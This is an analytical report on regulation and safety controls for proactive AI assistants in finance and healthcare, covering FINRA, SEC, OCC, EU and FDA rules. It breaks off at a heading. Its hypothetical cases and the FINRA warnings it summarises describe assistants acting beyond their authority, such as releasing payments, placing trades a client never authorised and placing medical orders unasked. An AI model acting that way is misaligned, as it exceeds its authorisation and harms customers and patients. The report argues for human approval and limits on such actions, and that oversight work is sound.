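# Safety and reliability requirements for proactive AI assistants in finance and healthcare

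## How a proactive assistant works and why errors cost more in finance and healthcare

A proactive AI assistant is software that observes a person's work on a computer and starts or proposes tasks without waiting for a request. If an office worker copies figures from an email into a spreadsheet every Monday, the assistant may detect the pattern and offer to do the copying, or do it without asking. Recent versions combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard.

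Staff at banks, insurers and hospitals move the same kinds of information between the same systems all day, often by hand. A wrong guess can do more harm there than in most offices, because the repeated task may end in a payment or a prescription. A mistaken spreadsheet row can be corrected later, but money sent to the wrong account may be gone within hours.

### The cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with capture. The assistant collects screenshots, or it collects events, which are records of clicks, typed text and opened windows. Skan AI, a company that sells observation software to large employers, puts a program on each employee's desktop that takes screenshots and processes them on the same machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Skan AI raises $63M to give AI agents a map* (2026), the images stay there, and the company's central platform receives anonymised metadata: which applications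 people used, in what order, and where they made decisions. (Customers choose which applications the program observes and can mask sensitive fields before it stores anything, according to Garg, in *How Skan AI Protects Privacy by Design*.)

The software combines many such captures into a learned routine, a repeated sequence of steps and the conditions for taking them. In "pay the invoice if the amount matches the purchase order," paying is the step and the match is the condition. Conditions are harder to learn because people often check them by eye without clicking on anything. Skan AI's product page *Turn real work into AI that works* describes the result as the "ideal path" through a process, which the company derives from how a customer's best teams handle decisions and exceptions. In *Behind the Term Sheet* (2026), an interview published by Skan AI investor Cathay Innovation, co-founder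 Manish Garg argues that nobody trains a new employee with a manual alone, and that someone has to show the newcomer the exceptions and shortcuts. That seems right, but some shortcuts are workarounds, departures from official procedure that staff use to get work done, and these look much like skilled shortcuts on a screenshot.

Next the assistant meets a new situation and has to infer intent, that is, guess from observed behaviour what the user wants done. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test for proactive assistants, expresses this step mathematically. An ordinary agent that operates a screen picks each action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *s*, *I*, *H*), where *s* is the current screenshot, *I* is the user's instruction and *H* is the history of earlier screens and actions. Without *I*, it does nothing. A proactive agent gets no instruction, so it has to estimate one by finding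 the set of intents *I* with the highest probability Pr(*I* | *T*, *P*), where *T* is a series of screenshots and *P* is a profile of the user.

The researchers give a harmless example in which two friends chat about a weekend meal and the assistant proposes to book a table and add a calendar entry. Their test uses 100 recordings of about 32 screenshots each. Many recordings mix several tasks, and all include idle scrolling or unrelated browsing. Some contain no intent at all, so the right answer is to propose nothing. Three people looked at each recording, and the researchers kept only the intents that at least two of them named. The right answers therefore reflect what onlookers agree the user probably wants. That is good enough for a dinner booking, but a payment needs the agreement of the person responsible for it.

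Finally, the assistant uses its guess to make a suggestion, stage an action or execute one. A suggestion might be a note that an invoice looks ready to pay. A staged action is fully prepared but has no effect until a person releases it. A wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but if the assistant executes an action based on the same wrong guess, the action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. An unwarranted intervention is an action that the assistant starts although the user neither wanted nor authorised it. The assistant can then use the user's response (accept, correct or dismiss) in its next round of observation.

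### Chatbots, scripts and proactive assistants

A proactive assistant differs from office automation and chatbots in what starts a task and who decides on the steps. Offices already use both, and a buyer could easily mistake a proactive assistant for a more capable version of either.

| Type of software | What starts a task | Where the steps come from | What happens in an unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|
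| Chatbot | A person's request | The request, plus the model's general knowledge | The person can rephrase or stop |
| Scripted automation | A schedule or trigger that a person set | Rules that a person wrote | The script halts, or applies its rule anyway |
| Proactive assistant | The assistant's reading of the situation | A routine extracted from observation | The assistant guesses, asks or does nothing |

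*Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for medicine. It describes most current AI tools as requiring the user to start every interaction, supply the context and interpret the output. Rule-based automation applies fixed logic to structured inputs, such as the fields of a form. AI agents can work through free text and handle unforeseen cases, which makes them attractive but also makes their reliability harder to guarantee.

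When a script pays the wrong supplier, a reviewer can find the faulty line and ask the person who wrote it. When software has learned a routine from recordings of a clerk's work, the reviewer has no author to ask. The clerk did not set out to write a rule and might be surprised by the one the software inferred.

These categories can overlap. Skan AI says its agents run repeatable work deterministically, so that the same input gives the same result, and use a model's reasoning only where the work calls for judgement. A learned routine can therefore become much like a script. Someone still has to read and approve it, because no one wrote it deliberately. Similarly, software that helps with a form at a nurse's request becomes proactive if it opens the form unasked, even if it makes the same clicks.

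### Systems in use in 2026

Large US banks already run the observing half of the cycle. Skan AI counts seven of the ten biggest among its customers. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that its software followed 1,500 finance staff at one large US bank and recorded 11.2 million context switches, when a worker turns from one thing to another. Skan AI used this record to identify $37 million of what it calls operational friction. Agents built on the observations cut the cost per transaction by 32 percent and raised throughput by 41 percent, saving $18 million a year.

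Dina (2026) points out in *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* that all of these numbers are Skan AI's own. They all measure speed and money, and none shows how often the agents got a transaction wrong or made one that nobody wanted. In the interview with Cathay Innovation, the company's chief executive describes finance as a field with "near-zero tolerance for error" and puts the largest deployment at more than 35,000 desktops. Cathay Innovation also reports, as a sign of progress, that some customers now skip pilots and go straight into production, which is hard to reconcile with a near-zero tolerance for error.

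The clearest public example of an assistant taking actions in health care is OpenAI's computer-use agents for health care teams, announced on November 16, 2026, which click, type and move between applications as a person would. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an MRI scan, where the information the insurer needs may already be in the patient's record, but a staff member has to find it and enter it again in the insurer's portal. An agent can do both. OpenAI lists Abridge, Ambience, Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health as partners, and says that organisations can configure approvals, set what an agent may access and record audit logs. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes the work at these companies as tests, with tasks including referrals and prior authorisations (an insurer's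 advance approval of a treatment).

*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) also summarises safety results published by OpenAI. Physicians designed simulated tasks like those in a clinic's electronic inbox. In one, the model GPT-6 Astra read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver and a separate note for the chart. A clinician had to approve both before the instructions could be sent or the note signed. Across 325 tasks, reviewers rated 99 percent of the model's actions clinically safe.

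That is a strong result. In a 2025 test cited by Chu and colleagues, the best models completed only 70 percent of clinical tasks and had the most trouble with those that changed a record, though the two tests measure different things. Still, if one task in a hundred went wrong at a clinic that gave the agent 60 tasks a day, staff would face about three unsafe results every working week. A sample of 325 is also too small to reliably distinguish an error rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. The fracture example was safe partly because the agent stopped short of sending and signing.

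Software that starts work on its own initiative is also on the market. Foroudian (2026), in *Dots*, describes OpenAI's Dots as agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, build a memory of the user's preferences, advance tasks in the background and can be set to require approval for certain actions. Anthropic revealed a competitor, Claude Duet, on October 21, 2026, although Schoon (2026), in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*, notes that it was not yet widely available. Both are general office products. In medicine, Chu and colleagues report that agents at Ochsner Health, a US health system, continuously review primary care providers' patient lists and contact patients about screenings and laboratory tests.

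### Releases, signatures and records

Long before AI, a single error in finance or medicine could do serious harm, and both fields dealt with this largely by making sure that one person's mistake could not take effect on its own.

In finance the usual method is dual control, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes rule. One person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it. This guards against theft as well as error, since a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. It adds little protection if the second person approves transactions without checking them.

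A clinical order is an instruction to give a patient a drug, test or treatment. A nurse may fill in every field, but the order remains a draft until a clinician with the legal authority to prescribe or order signs it. Once it is signed, a pharmacy or laboratory will act on it, and the signer is responsible for its contents.

An assistant can prepare a payment without releasing it, or a medical order without signing it, so both fields already have a natural stopping point. It can do nearly all of the preparation without moving any money or medicine.

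Both fields also keep an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record from which someone can later reconstruct an action and the reasons for it. A traditional trail shows who entered a transaction, who approved it and when. If a proactive assistant starts a task, the trail must also show why, because an investigator has no clerk to ask.

### The payments clerk

A bank clerk might, for example, handle invoices from the bank's own suppliers. Many of them recur every month, such as those for cleaning, software licences and office rent.

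1. A colleague enters the supplier's invoice in the payment system, with the amount, the due date and the account to pay.
2. The clerk opens the entry and compares it with the contract or purchase order.
3. The clerk compares the account number with the one on file. If it has changed, the clerk telephones the supplier on a number the bank already holds.
4. The clerk releases the payment, and the system sends the money.

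The colleague is accountable for the entry, the clerk for the release, and their manager for keeping the two roles separate. The assistant is not accountable for any step it performs, so a person must be accountable for each one.

Now suppose a fraudster poses as the cleaning company and emails new bank details, and the colleague updates the account on file in good faith. The assistant has watched the clerk release this supplier's invoice for eleven months in a row, with no reason to phone the supplier first. It may never have recorded such a call anyway, because phone conversations don't appear on the screen. The assistant releases the twelfth payment to the fraudster, and the cleaning company is still owed its money. Depending on the type of payment, the bank may have a few hours to recall it or no right to recall it at all.

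Dual control also has a weakness here. If one assistant enters a payment for the colleague and then releases it for the clerk, the record may show two names even though the same software did both steps.

### The clinic nurse

The second case is a nurse who prepares repeat prescriptions for patients on long-term medicines and has no authority to prescribe.

1. A request for a further supply arrives from a patient or a pharmacy.
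2. The nurse opens the patient's record and checks the current drug and dose, recent test results and the date of the last appointment.
3. The nurse drafts the prescription and places it, unsigned, in the doctor's queue.
4. The doctor reviews the draft and signs it, and the system sends it to the pharmacy.

The doctor answers for the prescription. The nurse answers for preparing it with care, and the clinic for the system they both work in.

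Suppose a patient has taken the same dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for six months. Doctors adjust the dose based on regular blood tests, because too much can cause serious bleeding and too little can allow a clot. Last week, after a test, the doctor lowered the dose and recorded the change in a free-text note, but the assistant drafts the next prescription at the old dose. Until the doctor signs the draft, the error harms nobody and takes seconds to fix. But the draft looks exactly like the last six, which were all correct. If the doctor signs it, the patient may take too much warfarin for weeks before a bleed or the next blood test reveals the mistake.

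### What one error costs

Chu and colleagues propose sorting clinical tasks by how much harm an error could do and whether the task is reversible. They would begin pilots with reversible, low-risk tasks. They consider irreversible, high-risk decisions, such as ordering medications, unsuitable for AI agents in the near term. The proposal was made for dermatology and does not come from a trial, but the same two criteria fit payments well.

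The clerk's and the nurse's jobs each include some steps that are easy to undo and others that may not be. Drafting a warfarin prescription is easy to undo, but signing it may not be, even though both steps happen on the same screen a minute apart. Preparing a supplier's payment commits nobody to anything until the payment is released. Asking whether an assistant may "handle invoices" or "handle repeat prescriptions" is therefore too broad to be much use.

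Repetition adds to the harm. A tired clerk who misreads an invoice makes one mistake, but an assistant that has learned a wrong condition makes the same mistake every time the condition comes up, and each instance looks like ordinary work. For example, if its routine keeps sending money to a supplier's old account after the supplier has changed banks, it will misdirect payments to every supplier that changes banks until one of them reports a missing payment.

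## What financial regulators expect before an assistant acts

If a bank's assistant sends money to the wrong account, the bank cannot blame the software. The legal duties fall on the firm and the people who run it, and few of them depend on whether a clerk or a program did the work. Many of these duties are binding because they come from statutes, regulations or the rules of an industry regulator, and a firm that breaks one can be fined or sued. Guidance, which is not binding, describes how supervisors think a careful firm would behave. Ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but may help to show that the firm neglected a binding duty.

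Nearly everything US financial regulators published about AI agents in 2026 is guidance, so a compliance officer who read only the documents with AI in the title would miss most of the law.

### Duties that apply whoever does the work

US brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110 also generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities. A firm would have trouble reconciling this restriction with using a single assistant to prepare a transaction and then review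 it.

Another FINRA rule, 3260, bars a broker from using discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the arrangement. This rule is especially relevant to proactive assistants. Suppose an assistant notices that a broker rebalances a client's portfolio every quarter, and it places the fourth-quarter trades itself. Even if the broker would have chosen the same trades, nobody asked the client, and the broker's past behaviour does not count as written authorisation.

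Dual control is nearly universal, but its legal basis is indirect. The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. Federal safety and soundness standards also call for internal controls suited to a bank's size and risks. Neither sets an amount above which two people must approve a payment. Banks set that threshold in their own policies, as a well-tried way to meet the broader duty, and auditors check whether staff follow them. One assistant working under two people's logins would appear to comply with such a policy without providing two independent approvals.

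For trading, the SEC went further and required limits that work before an order reaches the market. Its 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to any broker-dealer with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system. The firm's systems must block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, these safeguards must be under the firm's direct and exclusive control. The firm must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed of modern markets.

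Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, shows why the rule matters for software that acts without being asked. On August 1, 2012, Knight, then one of the largest US stock traders, installed new code on its order-routing servers but missed one of them. Old code on that server started running again. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades, which cost the firm over $460 million. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year. A hard limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders whether or not anyone read the emails.

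Payments from consumers' accounts come under a different binding rule, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, but a consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose whatever the thief takes after those 60 days. A bank that says the consumer authorised a transfer has to prove it.

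Those limits apply to theft, but if the bank's own assistant moves a customer's money by mistake, the customer should lose nothing. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, consumers are not liable for mistaken or fraudulent transfers by a bank's employees, and a bank would struggle to argue that its software should be treated more leniently. The position is less clear when the customer runs the assistant. A consumer who gives a friend their card is generally liable for what the friend spends until the consumer tells the bank that the friend is no longer authorized to use it. Regulation E has no equivalent provision written for an AI agent that holds the customer's password.

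None of this helps the bank with the supplier invoice in the earlier example, because Regulation E protects consumers and the bank itself is the payer.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on how to build, test and monitor bank models, was the main US text on the risks of those models until 2026. On April 17 of that year, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge," in which objective experts examine a model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it, including models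 from vendors that won't disclose their code.

However, the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for such tools. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), adds that the three regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

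The guidance excludes more than generative AI. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, so it also leaves out deterministic, rule-based software that isn't based on such theories. An assistant might use a large language model to learn a routine and then run the finished routine as a fixed script, much as Skan AI describes. The learning falls outside the guidance because it is generative AI, and the script may fall outside because it is too simple. A fraud score that the assistant consults could still be in scope, but the decision to pay might not be.

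Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank would not be criticized just for failing to validate its assistant, but if the assistant then drained customers' accounts, the agencies could treat the missing validation as poor management of model risk.

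I would expect a careful bank to borrow the methods anyway.

It warns that a sound model can still carry high risk if people misapply it, which is especially relevant to learned routines. A routine that works for a cleaning company with a fixed monthly fee may fail for a building contractor whose invoices change with every job.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

In November the OCC addressed agents directly. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, gives its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business, including payments and credit decisions. The name is misleading. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but the OCC, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential.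 An assistant that pays invoices counts. (The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.)

The framework is guidance for examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most banks planning to deploy an assistant will surely still read the framework closely, since it contains the questions an examiner may ask.

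Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, and that technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This fills part of the gap in the April guidance, because a script too simple to count as a model now gets attention for what it can do.

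The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars." Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The right-hand column applies a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), to a proactive assistant.

| Pillar | Components | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | List what the assistant may do, what may start it, and when a person must review or suspend it |
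| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Rate each use before deployment and after any material change |
| Control | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; model risk management extensions; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Decide who approves what, and keep the assistant's permissions narrow |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; human oversight again | Name an accountable executive and an owner for each use, and track rare, costly errors as well as averages |
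| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity again | Rehearse how staff would stop the assistant and carry on without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Gather evidence that the controls still work, including those a vendor runs |

The first row is harder to document for a proactive assistant than for a chatbot. A bank may document who or what can invoke the system, which for a chatbot is a list of employees. A proactive assistant invokes itself, so the bank would have to list the observations that can start a task. An examiner can test a condition such as "an invoice has arrived and its amount and account number match the contract", but not "the assistant infers that the clerk wants to pay".

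The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster lists consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a use needs.

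"Practical ability" is the important part because a supervisor watching a dashboard may have full authority to stop an instant payment but be unable to do so if it settles in seconds and the bank has no right to recall it. This kind of monitoring suits work that staff can reverse, such as matching entries in a ledger. An irreversible payment needs either a person's approval beforehand or an automatic limit that keeps the possible loss small.

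The OCC's framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may consider factors including the consequence of a decision, whether staff can reverse it, its effect on customers and finances, the assistant's autonomy and the scope of its permissions. This is close to sorting by consequence tier, which groups actions by the harm an error could do and how far staff can undo it. Because the OCC's tiers are only illustrative, a bank may define its own and place each action in one, with the release of a payment to a newly changed account near the highest-risk end.

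### What FINRA says about agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report includes a page on AI agents, which it defines as systems that can plan, decide and act for a user without predefined rules. The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval, agents that go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and reasoning with so many steps that people cannot easily trace it. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new legal requirements.

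A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA became more specific a year later, in its report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. It warns that agents can act beyond their intended scope and compound errors that began as hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Its suggested safeguards include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

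That last suggestion is the clearest limit any US financial regulator has proposed for agents, and following it would rule out much of what vendors hope to sell. It isn't binding, so a brokerage firm breaks no rule merely by letting an agent release payments. But Rule 3110 requires the firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. If a payment goes wrong, the firm will have to explain how its system met that standard when it gave an agent access that its regulator had advised against.

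An assistant could still be useful under this suggestion. Software with no access to the payment system can compare an invoice with a contract, flag a changed account number and prepare the details for a clerk to enter. It cannot stage the payment in the system, so the clerk spends a minute or so typing in the details, with some risk of error.

### Supervisory discretion or stricter law

US banking agencies have chosen to rely on examiners' judgement. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance stopped short of rules. The OCC explains this choice by saying that the technology is changing quickly and that banks differ in size, complexity and risk. These reasons have some merit, since a detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have been about chatbots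 and might have missed a simple script that could move money.

Despite this discretion, in October 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

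State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, helps explain what may be lost. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so it is harder to say who is responsible for the result.

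Discretion also depends on examiners being willing and able to object early, which has become harder. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule in 2026 that raises the bar for formal supervisory criticism and leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC will issue a "matter requiring attention," a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only if the problem meets a listed standard, and that it must tailor such demands to financial risk. But a $40,000 payment to the wrong account could ruin a small business and barely register in a large bank's finances.

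On balance, the attorneys general have the better argument about what should happen before an error. Existing law deals reasonably well with the aftermath, since it makes the bank repay consumers and holds it responsible for its controls. But no binding federal rule specifically requires a bank to test a payment agent before turning it on. Congress could model a fix on the market access rule, which sets hard limits on what may reach the market and applies them to every order, whether a trader, a script or an agent produced it. A similar rule for payments would not need to mention AI or anticipate future technology.

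### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that buys the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

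These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most office work is not classed as high-risk. Assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting a credit score are high-risk uses, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An assistant that scores loan applicants would therefore be covered, but one that pays the bank's cleaning company normally would not. Some uses of AI to monitor and evaluate workers are also high-risk, which can matter for the part of an assistant that observes staff.

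A proactive assistant could become high-risk without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a bank buys a general office assistant, which watches loan officers and learns to put weak applications last. If the bank adopts that routine, it may have changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. If so, Article 25 treats the bank as the provider, with the much heavier duties of a company that builds such systems. Someone should therefore check each learned routine's legal category as well as its accuracy.

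Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring and the other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

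Until December 2027, the main binding EU rule on automated loan decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

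Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have advised that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a loan officer who clicks "approve" on everything does not count as human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An assistant that only recommends refusing a loan may therefore come under Article 22 if loan officers nearly always follow its recommendations. The article generally does not cover payments to companies, because it protects individuals.

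### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its financial regulators apply existing binding rules, above all the Senior Managers Regime, under which a named executive is personally accountable for each major area of a firm. If a bank deploys an assistant in its payments department, a senior manager is responsible for what happens there. UK law, like EU law, generally requires a payment provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 for decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records, but people can still ask for human intervention.

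Singapore relies more on guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents as well as older models. In January 2026 the government followed with a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and keep people meaningfully accountable. Breaking the Monetary Authority's guidelines can count against a firm when the regulator assesses its risk, but it is not an offence.

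### Who must approve five common actions

The table applies US rules to five tasks that a proactive assistant might take on. Binding law more often requires a firm to have a system that works than to have someone approve individual actions, and it usually leaves the choice of approver to the firm. The exceptions, where someone must approve the action, involve customers' money, their trades and what a broker tells them. Record-keeping rules apply to all five tasks.

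| Action | Who must approve it | Binding rules | Guidance and usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Nobody, while it remains a draft. At a brokerage firm, a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) must generally approve a message to more than 25 retail investors before it goes out | FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | The OCC treats internal drafting as a lower-risk example |
| Reconcile an account | No rule names an approver for each match | The Exchange Act requires public companies to compare recorded assets with actual ones and act on differences | A second person usually approves corrections to the ledger |
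| Release a payment | Whoever the bank's policy authorises. A payment from a consumer's account also needs the consumer's authority | Regulation E for consumers; Exchange Act accounting controls for public companies | Dual control; FINRA suggests keeping agents out of payment systems |
| Place a trade | The customer, or a named person with the customer's written authority. Automatic limits must check the order before it reaches the market | FINRA Rules 3260 and 3110; SEC Rule 15c3-5 | FINRA suggests keeping agents out of trading systems |
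| Close a money-laundering alert | No rule names an approver, but the firm must report suspicious activity, usually within 30 days of detecting it | Bank Secrecy Act rules; FINRA Rule 3310 for brokerage firms | A trained analyst usually decides, and a second person checks a sample |

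## What health regulators expect before an assistant acts

Financial rules mostly let a bank decide who approves a payment, but for many actions health law specifies the kind of professional who must sign. A US clinic that wants to use a proactive assistant needs to know whether the software is a medical device and whether a licensed person must approve each action. The first question is mainly the manufacturer's responsibility, but the second is the clinic's, whatever software it buys. Even software that is not a medical device may lack the legal authority to order a blood test.

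### When software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. A product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and this can include software. Most devices that pose more than a low risk need the FDA's permission before they go on sale.

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the definition. Software for a health facility's administration, such as billing and scheduling, is no longer a device. Neither is decision support, which helps a clinician decide what to do, if it meets all four of these criteria:

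1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

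FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to one issued 23 days earlier, which had replaced FDA's 2022 guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the January changes incremental. The guidance is not legally binding, but the four criteria are, because they are in the statute.

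The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. FDA reads the third criterion as requiring multiple options, so a single specific answer normally fails it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. That software is still legally a device. FDA has said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the requirements, and it can change that policy without Congress.

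### Why software that acts sits badly with the exemption

Software that acts without being asked, as a proactive assistant does, can still qualify for FDA's exemption. One of FDA's examples of an exempt function reminds a clinician that a diabetic patient is due for a hemoglobin A1c test, a measure of average blood sugar. The software works this out from the diagnosis and the date of the last test.

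An assistant that orders the test itself no longer fits the exemption. It is not making a recommendation, and FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software meant to "replace or direct" a professional's judgement. The fourth criterion depends on the professional having time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation before deciding, and an assistant that places the order itself removes that time. The software in FDA's exempt examples lists options, flags problems and issues reminders, but does not place orders.

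A staged order comes closer to what regulators expect, but the clinician must be able to see why the assistant prepared it. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the information the software used, how its developers built and validated it, and which patient data are missing or unexpected. Orders based on a learned routine are harder to justify, because the actual reason may be that the doctor ordered the same thing for the last nine patients who looked similar, which is neither a guideline nor a study. FDA accepts order sets tailored to a clinician's preference if they are based on evidence and the clinician chooses from them. A clinic could therefore compare a learned routine with the relevant guideline and have the assistant cite the guideline when it offers the order.

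The warfarin case from the clinic is harder to classify. If the assistant only copies the last prescription into a new draft, its maker could argue that it is doing clerical work. If it works out a new dose from the latest blood test, it is giving a specific treatment output, and FDA's leniency would apply only if no other dose were clinically appropriate. In both cases the doctor needs to know that the assistant has not read the free-text notes.

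An assistant that interprets a heart tracing or X-ray open on a nurse's screen fails the first criterion for the exemption, though it may read the radiologist's written report. The exemption also covers only software for health care professionals. FDA includes nurses, pharmacists and other licensed, registered or certified staff in that group, but not a receptionist without such a credential. Software that advises patients directly is a device. Software for urgent decisions is not exempt either, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. An alert that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device.

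General office assistants are also difficult to regulate because device law depends on what the maker intends. A company that sells software for repetitive computer work makes no medical claim, but a clinic might install the software and have it learn to adjust insulin doses because a nurse practitioner does so every afternoon. The software would then be doing the work of a medical device that nobody submitted to FDA. Unlike the EU's AI Act, US device law is unclear about whether the clinic takes on the maker's duties, and FDA does not regulate how clinicians practise medicine. The clinic would do best to block any clinical routine it has not reviewed.

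### What FDA has said about agents

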